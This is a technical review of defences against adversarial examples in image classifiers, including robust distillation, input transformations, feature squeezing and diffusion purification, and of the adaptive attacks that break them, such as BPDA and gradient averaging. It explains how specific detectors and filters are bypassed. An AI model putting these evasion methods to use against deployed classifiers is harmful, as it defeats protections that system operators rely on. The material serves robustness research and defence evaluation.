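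In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also require the designers of a defence to build an adaptive attack against it once it is fully specified. They recommend running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. Papernot and McDaniel used existing attacks and reported each one's results separately.

Nobody seems to have published an attack on the revision, but its components have been attacked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detection methods, including Grosse and colleagues' outlier class. On MNIST, that class caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class network directly, they succeeded every time, and the mean $L_2$ distance rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

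Their attack worked despite the outlier class because it raises the target's logit above all the others, including the outlier's. The revised network also has eleven outputs, so the same attack should run on it without modification. It might need to change the input more, since the labels and the penalty are different.

Carlini and Wagner also studied a detector that keeps dropout on at test time and rejects images whose outputs vary too much. It was harder to beat, and their first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They report, however, that new loss functions defeated all ten detection methods they studied. The difficulty of attacking this detector wouldn't carry over to the revision, which uses dropout to make the labels rather than to screen inputs.

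### Adversarially robust distillation

Papernot and McDaniel suggested combining their method with adversarial training. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined adversarial training with ordinary distillation instead. They wanted robust networks small enough for phones, so a large, adversarially trained teacher passes its behaviour to a small student. Their method, ARD, minimises this loss:

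$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \alpha T^2 \, \mathrm{KL}\left(F^d(x+\delta), F(x)\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell\left(F^d(x), y\right) \right]$$

$F$ is the teacher and $F^d$ is the student, both with softmax temperature $T$. At each training step, PGD searches for the change $\delta$, within the allowed size, that most increases the student's loss for the correct class $y$. The first term measures how far the student's probabilities on the altered image are from the teacher's on the clean one, so training pushes the student to match the teacher's clean-image outputs even under attack. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. The second term is the usual loss on hard labels, which Goldblum and colleagues left out of most experiments by setting $\alpha = 1$.

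Unlike the 2016 method, ARD uses adversarial examples to train both networks, and the student can have any architecture. In one experiment it had about 5% as many weights as the teacher.

ARD also seems to avoid the logit growth that masked gradients in the 2016 method, which trained its teacher at a high temperature. Goldblum and colleagues mention a temperature only for the distillation step, so their teachers' logits were probably of ordinary size. Teacher and student divide their logits by the same $T$, so the student matches the teacher best when its logits are also of ordinary size.

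This would explain an otherwise odd result. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary teacher at $T = 30$ on clean images, and PGD reduced the student's accuracy to zero, whereas the network that Xuan and colleagues trained on hard labels at the same temperature appeared to withstand PGD on 91% of images. Goldblum and colleagues seem to have tested ordinary distillation, which never produced the masking, although they present their result as confirmation that defensive distillation doesn't work.

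### Where the robustness comes from

Goldblum and colleagues varied the teacher separately from the student's training images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the student, MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices. The teacher is ResNet-18, which is about five times larger. The attack is 20-step PGD, which can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Teacher | Student's training images | No attack | PGD |
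|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Ordinary | Perturbed | 84.18 | 44.61 |
| Adversarially trained | Perturbed | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| None (hard labels) | Perturbed | 80.50 | 46.90 |

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher gave no protection without perturbed images. Training on perturbed images with hard labels gave 46.90% robust accuracy. Replacing the hard labels with a robust teacher's soft labels raised this by 3.3 points, while using an ordinary teacher's soft labels lowered it by 2.3 points. Adversarial examples therefore supplied nearly all the robustness in this experiment, and soft labels added a small amount when the teacher was robust.

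The student in the second row also depended on adversarial training, although it was not itself trained on adversarial examples. Its teacher was trained on them, and the soft labels passed on some of what the teacher had learned.

This kind of transfer is also unreliable. When the adversarially trained teacher was WideResNet, a much larger network, a MobileNetV2 student trained on clean images kept only 5.46% accuracy under PGD, although the teacher itself was slightly more robust than ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the student's accuracy was 1.30%. ARD worked in both cases, and its CIFAR-100 student reached 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%. However, ARD took as long as adversarial training, 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 5 hours for clean distillation.

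Temperature had little effect on the robustness of ARD students. Those trained at temperatures from 1 to 50 kept between 48.77% and 50.42% accuracy under PGD, with 49.57% at $T = 1$. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, the apparent protection almost disappeared at $T = 1$.

The weight of the hard labels mattered far more for students trained on clean images. Giving the hard labels 5% of the weight reduced accuracy under PGD from 38.21% to 9.65%, and giving them half reduced it to 2.73%.

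*Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2026) reports a robust student trained only on clean images, with four adversarially trained teachers. The program gives more weight to the teachers whose logits are closest to the student's. Hard labels have 70% of the weight in the loss, far more than Goldblum and colleagues could use without their students losing robustness. Having several teachers might explain the difference. The claim is hard to assess, however, because Ullah and colleagues tested the student only with the fast gradient sign method, two variants of it and PGD, all of which follow the gradient of the loss. Adversarial examples from another network, or an attack that uses no gradients, would be a better check for gradient masking.

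### Low-Temperature Distillation

The method closest to the 2016 design is Low-Temperature Distillation, or LTD, from Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*. As in defensive distillation, an ordinary teacher produces soft labels for a student with the same architecture. The student's loss has two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{LTD}} = L\left(Z(x), \, p^{\,\tau}(x)\right) + \lambda \, \Delta L(x', x)$$

The first part of the loss compares the student's output on a clean image $x$ with $p^{\,\tau}(x)$, the teacher's probabilities at temperature $\tau$. The second part penalises any difference between the student's outputs on $x$ and on an adversarial version $x'$. This second part comes from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses hard labels in the first part of its own loss.

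Chen and Lee keep the student's own temperature the same in training and in use to avoid the enlarged logits of defensive distillation. They also keep $\tau$ low, because at high temperatures the labels give too much probability to classes unrelated to the image.

TRADES with hard labels provides the baseline, since LTD differs from it only in the labels. Chen and Lee tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, these are the percentages of test images classified correctly:

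| Labels | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (TRADES) | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Soft, $\tau = 1$ | 84.51 | 54.38 |
| Soft, $\tau = 5$ | 86.20 | 55.09 |
| Soft, $\tau = 10$ | 84.72 | 53.56 |
| Soft, $\tau = 12$ | 77.45 | 43.85 |
| Soft, $\tau = 15$ | 94.72 | 0.00 |

Adversarial training reaches 53 points without soft labels, and the best soft labels add two more. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar gain, but here the teacher is an ordinary one. Chen and Lee also tried an adversarially trained teacher and rejected it because the student's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell below 82%. The two groups disagree about which teacher is better, but in both experiments the labels make a small difference compared with the adversarial examples.

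At $\tau = 15$, robust accuracy during training was almost 100%, yet AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. Chen and Lee identify this as gradient masking, so fixing the student's temperature isn't enough to prevent it.

A likely reason is that very soft labels make the second part of the loss ineffective. Suppose the student gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If an attack swaps the top class with another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs is about 3.9. If the top probability is only 0.12, the same swap produces a divergence of about 0.005. The predicted class changes in both cases, but in the second this part of the loss stays close to zero.

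LTD helped more on harder datasets. Combined with another training technique that also perturbs the weights, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.86% to 31.13%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 42.08%, compared with 38.14% for an earlier network of the same architecture. Chen and Lee attribute this to images that show several objects or belong to overlapping classes. The ImageNet comparison is less controlled than the others because the two networks may have differed in more than the labels used to train them.

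### Results from 2026

Research on robust distillation now concentrates on small improvements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, retrained several methods under the same conditions and attacked them with AutoAttack. These are their results for a ResNet-18 student, with the same limit of 8/255 on each change:

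| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 82.50 | 48.04 | 24.68 |
| Squeeze training | 83.43 | 50.01 | 26.04 |
| ARD | 83.29 | 50.01 | 26.42 |
| AdaAD | 84.28 | 52.02 | 27.80 |
| CGARD | 82.96 | 52.46 | 28.49 |

Squeeze training is an improved form of adversarial training and also produced the WideResNet teacher for the distillation methods, so it is the fairest baseline. On CIFAR-10, ARD did no better than squeeze training the student directly, though it did 1.55 points better with a MobileNetV2 student.

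AdaAD trains the student on the perturbed image where it disagrees most with the teacher. CGARD, a newer method from Li and colleagues, searches for two perturbed images at once. One fools the student, while the other keeps the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the clean image. The student learns from the teacher's outputs for both. On CIFAR-10, CGARD beats AdaAD by 0.44 points, or 44 of the 10,000 test images, but loses 1.32 points of accuracy on clean images.

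*CARD* (2026) describes an addition to existing distillation losses. On a ten-class set of small photographs, the addition improved both clean and robust accuracy with one base method, but with ARD and AdaAD it improved some measures and worsened others.

The choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of method. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) ran five distillation methods with two robust teachers. The students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with one teacher and 50.59% with the other, a network trained with LTD. With the same teacher, the best and worst methods differed by only four to six points. Across a range of public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

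Lee and Chung attribute this to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks in six different ways, and all 60 failed to classify the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images robustly. For a larger WideResNet, the number was only 1,559. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising irrelevant details, which makes the student easier to attack. The LTD teacher was much less confident about them, so its students could match it with less memorising.

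They prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer network that cannot represent one of the useful features in its data. With a confident teacher, the training gradients on the affected images are almost identical to those from hard labels, and the student's error rate under attack stays at about one half or higher. With an uncertain teacher, the error rate approaches zero. The proof covers only two classes, so the soft labels can't indicate which of several wrong answers an image resembles. In this model, soft labels help only by being less confident, like the 2017 revision's labels for images on which the first network is uncertain.

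## Fixed image transformations before the classifier

Distillation gives the classifier a new set of weights. The opposite approach is to keep the existing classifier and alter each image before the classifier receives it. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the step that alters the image, the defended system is

$$\hat{f}(x) = f(g(x))$$

Many of these defences use a transformation $g$ that returns nearly the same image, so $g(x) \approx x$. Their developers hope that $g$ removes an attacker's small changes but keeps what the classifier needs. Some train a network to do this, but the simplest choices for $g$ are fixed rules, such as rounding the colour values or compressing the file.

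### Why leave the classifier alone?

A company that has bought a finished model, or sends its images to a hosted one, usually can't distil it, because distillation needs the training data and control over training. But the company can still filter images before they reach the model. In *GraCIAS*, Shukla, Turaga and Anand (2020) argue for such filters in systems already in use. They note that training one robust ImageNet network took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, and that a method about five times faster still needed 128 specialised chips. A filter that processes one image at a time doesn't need such hardware.

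A filter also isn't specific to one network or one kind of attack, and developers can combine it with other defences. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) placed a filter that turns every pixel black or white in front of an MNIST network, and they report that it adds almost no computation. They then attacked with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in adversarial training. The adversarially trained network alone classified 14.84% of the images correctly, compared with 87.60% for an ordinary network with the filter and 94.21% for the adversarially trained network with the filter. However, they did not adapt the attack to the filter.

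Even some supporters of filters don't recommend relying on one alone. *Shield* (2018) presents a defence based on JPEG compression and describes it as easy to add to other defences and not meant to be used by itself.

### How the transformations work

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs.

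**Bit-depth reduction** rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which leaves eight levels instead of the usual 256. On a scale from 0 to 1, the levels are about 0.14 apart. Values of 0.30 and 0.33 both round to 0.29, so rounding removes an attacker's change from one to the other. But if the attacker raises 0.35 to 0.38, the rounded value goes from 0.29 to 0.43, a change nearly five times larger. If the values are evenly spread, a change of 0.03 crosses a rounding threshold about one time in five. Rounding therefore removes most small changes but magnifies the rest, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can choose changes that cross them.

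**JPEG compression** represents each small block of an image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. This rounding may remove an adversarial change made of faint, fine detail. Guo and colleagues used a quality setting of 75 out of 100. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which even a quality setting of 10 undid at most 30% of the successful adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method.

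**Total variance minimisation** drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the others. It looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z} \; \| M \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

$M$ is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for those it drops, and the attacker can't predict which pixels it keeps. The first term keeps $z$ close to the input at the remaining pixels. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels, so minimising it smooths away specks and faint texture.

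**Image quilting** rebuilds the photograph from patches of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from the ImageNet training images. For each position in the input, the program finds the stored patches with the most similar pixel values. It uses the closest one, or picks one of the ten closest at random, and hides the seams where patches overlap. Every pixel in the result comes from a clean photograph, though the attacker can still influence which patches the program selects. Quilting also needs a supply of clean images.

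**Cropping and rescaling** takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions for them. This changes the position and scale of the adversarial pattern, which often has to line up precisely with the image to work.

### The ImageNet study

Guo and colleagues used four untargeted attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. They measured an attack's strength as the $L_2$ size of the change divided by the $L_2$ size of the image, and tested strengths up to about 0.08.

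Most of the tests were either grey-box or black-box. The grey-box attacker has the architecture and weights of the classifier $f$ but doesn't know about the transformation $g$. This attacker makes adversarial examples for $f$, while the deployed system computes $f(g(x))$, so the attack isn't adaptive.

In the first experiments, the transformations were placed in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that classified 76% of unaltered images correctly. Without a transformation, the attacks nearly always succeeded. With random crops, the network classified 40% to 60% of the adversarial images correctly, and with total variance minimisation or quilting, it classified 30% to 40% correctly. With quilting, accuracy hardly fell further under stronger attacks, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

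Guo and colleagues then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images. They count this as a black-box test because the attacker made those images on the original network, without access to the new ones. Quilting now stopped 80% to 90% of all four attacks. This is a fairly weak form of black-box attack, since the attacker relies entirely on transfer and never queries the defended system to train a substitute.

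In a harder test, the attacker had the weights of the retrained networks but still didn't know about the transformation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression gave little protection. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly with the other three transformations, for attacks of strength 0.06. The last row is for a network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples from several networks.

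| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Repeated fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Overall, Guo and colleagues report that their best defences stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

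The comparison with adversarial training is uneven because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network, but not about the transformations in the other rows. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this difference. That network had also trained only on examples from the fast gradient sign method, which explains why it did well against that attack and badly against the others.

### When the classifier changes after all

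The best results in this study came from retrained classifiers. Cropping did well without retraining, but Guo and colleagues suggest this was partly because the ordinary ResNet-50 had already been trained on random crops. To reach the 90% figure, a developer therefore needs the training data and a full training run, as with distillation, but has to train only one network and can use ordinary labels. A customer who can only filter the inputs to someone else's model can expect only the weaker results of the first experiment.

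Some later defences rely on retraining even more. Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT (Raff and colleagues, 2019), picks several transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order and at random strengths. The pool includes swirling the image, adding noise, zooming and changing the colours. The result can look so different from the original that an ordinary classifier performs poorly on it. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, report that BaRT needs a retrained network to reach acceptable accuracy on unaltered images. Buffer Zones needs one too. It runs several classifiers, each behind its own secret transformation, and rejects an image unless they all agree. Shukla and colleagues suggest that BaRT may not strictly count as an input transformation defence, because it involves fine-tuning the classifier.

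Other designs train the classifier on transformed images from the start. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) use a $g$ that adds strong adversarial noise, changing values by as much as 0.2, to fool a second, simpler network. They train the classifier $f$ on the noisy images. In their own tests, $f$ was more robust than adversarially trained networks, but this $g$ can't be expected to work in front of a classifier that was trained without it.

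Transforming images before classification can require changes to the classifier's architecture, which the 2016 version of defensive distillation leaves unchanged. Mahfuz and colleagues compress each image into fewer numbers than the classifier's input layer takes. They either shrink the input layer and retrain the whole network, or add a layer that enlarges the data again and retrain only the first layer with weights.

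### Getting a gradient through the transformation

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, so it gives an attacker no usable derivative. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and they considered it a weak defence because backpropagation works through it. Total variance minimisation and quilting are random and hard to differentiate.

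Rounding the image before classification stops a standard gradient-based attack, but it does so by deliberately masking the gradient. To find the gradient of $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker has to multiply the gradient of $f$ by the derivative of $g$. That derivative is zero everywhere except at the rounding thresholds, so the product is zero too.

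In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe a way around each obstacle. For a non-differentiable step, the attacker runs the real transformation on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to $\hat{x}$ as if the transformation hadn't been there:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

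This works because $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The graph of rounding to eight levels is a staircase. Each step is flat, but the whole staircase rises as much as a straight diagonal line, so the attacker uses the slope of that line instead. A single small move may leave the rounded image unchanged, but many moves in a useful direction eventually push pixels across their rounding thresholds.

If $g$ changes the image too much for this, the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates $g$ and use its derivative, but must still run the real $g$ when computing the classifier's output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless. The method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, because it replaces $g$ only while computing gradients.

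When the transformation is random, the gradient for one random choice may not help against the next. The attacker therefore averages over many choices $t$ from the same distribution $T$:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants. The right side shows how to estimate it by transforming the image several times, computing a gradient each time and averaging the gradients. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices, but not which choice it will make next. Against another randomised defence, ten samples per step gave useful gradients.

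Athalye and colleagues used averaging against cropping, BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting. They first reproduced Guo and colleagues' results on a different ImageNet network, where the strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy at an attack strength of 0.01. That strength is about an eighth of the largest changes in the original study. At the same strength, Athalye and colleagues' own attack reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0% and produced its randomly chosen target class every time.

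"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports a similar result for a defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly resizes each image and adds a border of zeros. Accuracy was 32.8% when Xie and colleagues attacked the defence using a small, fixed set of random patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging over random samples made that attack practical and reduced accuracy to zero.

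These attacks show that the 60% and 90% figures depend on the attacker not knowing about the transformation. They don't contradict those figures, because they assume more knowledge than Guo and colleagues' grey-box attacker had. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

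*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) warns that attackers can often estimate the preprocessing even when it is secret, because there are only so many common choices. It proposes scrambling each file with a secret key, using a method based on the AES encryption standard. This too would presumably require retraining, because the classifier would have to learn from scrambled files.

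### Does more randomness help?

BaRT was partly a response to these attacks. Raff and colleagues tested it with both averaging and BPDA, and reported 24 times the accuracy under attack of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, suspected that the BPDA part of the test was too weak. They rebuilt BaRT, since its code wasn't public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per colour value. The attacks differed only in how they obtained the derivatives of the transformations:

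| Derivatives used in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 |
| Imitation networks for most transformations, as in the original test | 52.32 |
| Every transformation treated as if it left the image unchanged | 36.49 |
| Exact derivatives where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.24 |

Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of these networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. More than half of BaRT's apparent robustness in the original type of test came from the attack's poor gradients.

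Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest randomised defence they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning the transformations' settings automatically. Its accuracy on Imagenette was 70.79% under a standard averaging attack, 85.46% under AutoAttack, even with averaging, and 6.34% under their improved attack. High accuracy against a standard attack can therefore be very weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust.

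On CIFAR-10, the defence kept some robustness, with 29.91% accuracy under the improved attack by Sitawarin and colleagues. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29% for BaRT against a tailored white-box attack, and calls it one of the few defences that have held up at all under such attacks. But standard adversarial training does better on CIFAR-10, and in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, combining it with their random transformations did worse than adversarial training alone. These results are consistent with the general lesson in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to include it.

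Random transformations might still be useful against an attacker who can't see the weights. Mahmood and colleagues tested BaRT, Buffer Zones and seven other recent defences with black-box attacks, including one that trains a substitute model on the defended system's outputs. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on adversarial images by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

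### Feature squeezing

A transformation can also help to detect adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues run the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies, and compare the predictions. An ordinary photograph should get nearly the same answer after slight blurring. An adversarial example often won't, because the simplification disturbs the attacker's changes. They call the method feature squeezing. For simplifications $g_1, g_2, \ldots$, the score of an image is

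$$s(x) = \max_j \; \| f(x) - g'_j(x) \|_1, \qquad g'_j(x) = f(g_j(x))$$

where $f$ gives the list of class probabilities and $\| \cdot \|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The score is 0 if all the predictions agree exactly, and 2 if the classifier is certain of one class before a simplification and of another after it. The system rejects any image with a score above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using ordinary images alone, so that it rejects no more than about 5% of them. The classifier needs no retraining, but it has to run several times for each image.

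Xu and colleagues combined simplifications that suit different attacks. Reducing the bit depth removes small changes to many pixels, while a median filter removes large changes to a few. For the colour datasets they added a filter that averages similar patches from different parts of the image. They tested the detector on up to eleven attacks made without knowledge of it:

| Dataset | Successful adversarial examples caught (%) | Ordinary images rejected (%) |
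|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15 | 3.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53 | 4.93 |
| ImageNet | 85.94 | 8.33 |

The detector did worse on some attacks than its averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of the successful examples from the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes changes too large for their simplifications to remove.

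He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an adaptive attack on an earlier version of the detector. They searched for an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way before and after simplification. They followed gradients through the original and blurred copies. Bit-depth reduction has no gradient to follow, so they only checked its result after each step and restarted from different random points. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the detector's average score was 0.168 for the adversarial examples and 0.225 for the unaltered images, so by this measure the adversarial examples were less suspicious on average.

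With the defence, the average $L_2$ distance between the original and adversarial images rose from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 distance is still only about 3/255 per colour value if spread evenly. He et al. call the MNIST distance very small, but it is close to 5, the distance beyond which Papernot and McDaniel found that changes began to alter the digit itself.

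Xu and colleagues made this objection in their reply. They repeated the attack on their newer MNIST detector, which has a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the changes. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. Varying the rounding threshold at random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different thresholds at once raised it to 46.5%, with even larger changes. All these tests used MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white and rounding does little harm.

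Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the newer detector on CIFAR-10 as well, and didn't need an adaptive attack. They raised $\kappa$, the confidence constant in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Xu and colleagues had used a value of 10. These are the results of the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10:

| $\kappa$ | Wrong answer and no detection (%) | Mean $L_2$ distance | Mean largest change to a colour value |
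|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78 | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96 | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100 | 2.83 | 0.243 |

The repeated fast gradient sign method did even better on the last measure, getting past the detector on all 100 test images without changing any colour value by more than 0.07, or about 18/255. On MNIST, the same method needed changes of up to 0.9, which Sharma and Chen acknowledge are clearly visible. The objection about the size of the changes is therefore partly valid for MNIST, but much less so for colour photographs.

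## Learned purifiers and certified denoising

A purifier is a second neural network that has learned what ordinary images look like, whereas a fixed transformation applies the same rule to every image. The purifier replaces each input with a similar, ordinary-looking image before classification. This leaves the classifier's weights unchanged but requires training the purifier.

### Early purifiers

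Meng and Chen proposed MagNet in 2017. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images tends to rebuild unusual ones badly. MagNet rejects images with a large rebuilding error and sends the rebuilt versions of the others to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, made adversarial examples that fooled those autoencoders, and found that the examples also fooled MagNet. The changes to the images were only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

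Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. The defence searches for the generated image closest to each input and classifies that image instead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, so even a perfect search would not remove them. In practice the search is imperfect, which also hinders the attacker, and their attack on MNIST succeeded 45% of the time.

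### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training it sees ordinary images with different amounts of random noise and learns to predict the originals. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, starts from the input image instead:

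1. Add a set amount of noise to the image.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards in small steps to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)} \, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)} \, \epsilon$$

where $x_a$ is the input and $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. The factor $\alpha$ falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1, so a later $t^*$ means more noise. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ and about 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than five times the largest change that an attacker limited to 8/255 can make.

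The noise must be strong enough to remove the attacker's changes without destroying the content the classifier uses. Raising $t^*$, which sets the amount of noise, from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 91.03% to 89.02%, but raised accuracy under one attack from 77.43% to 81.40%.

Nie and colleagues support this trade-off with two theorems. The first proves that the distributions of clean and adversarial images get closer as the noise increases, though not how close they are at any particular $t^*$. The second limits the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability,

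$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + B(t^*)$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $B(t^*)$ is an amount that starts at zero and grows with the noise. This gives a reason to keep the noise low. It doesn't show that purification removes any of the attacker's change, because the whole of $\delta$ remains in the bound. The choice of $t^*$ therefore depends on experiments.

In its first tests, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the study. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it kept 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier. The researchers used 512 test images for each attack because the attacks were slow.

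### Better gradients, lower figures

Unlike JPEG compression or rounding, every step of DiffPure has a usable derivative. But an attacker who uses ordinary backpropagation needs a lot of memory, because it stores the internal values of every layer and DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times per image. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The resulting gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes no errors.

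Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient using fewer, larger denoising steps that removed the same amount of noise, so that ordinary backpropagation fit in memory. This gradient is approximate, but it made the attack much stronger. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients. They saved the image after each denoising step, then recomputed the network's internal values one step at a time during the backward pass. This takes about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, but its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

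The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier architecture and the same limit of 8/255. All the attacks average over random noise.

| Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Accuracy left (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA approximation | PGD | 86.08 | Du and colleagues |
| Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38 | Lee and Kim |
| Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64 | Nie and colleagues |
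| Fewer, larger steps | PGD | 46.84 | Lee and Kim |
| Exact | PGD | 41.76 | Du and colleagues |

More than half of the apparent robustness in the first row came from the attack's poor gradients. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar drop with a larger classifier, from 71.29% to 45.83%. On ImageNet, attacks with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 40.93% to 22% with ResNet-50 and from 44.39% to 34% with a wider network, though Du and colleagues used only 100 images.

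Other purifiers lost even more. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.59% to 24.06%. Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an older type of purifier, which uses an energy function instead of a diffusion model, from 54.90% to 6.08%.

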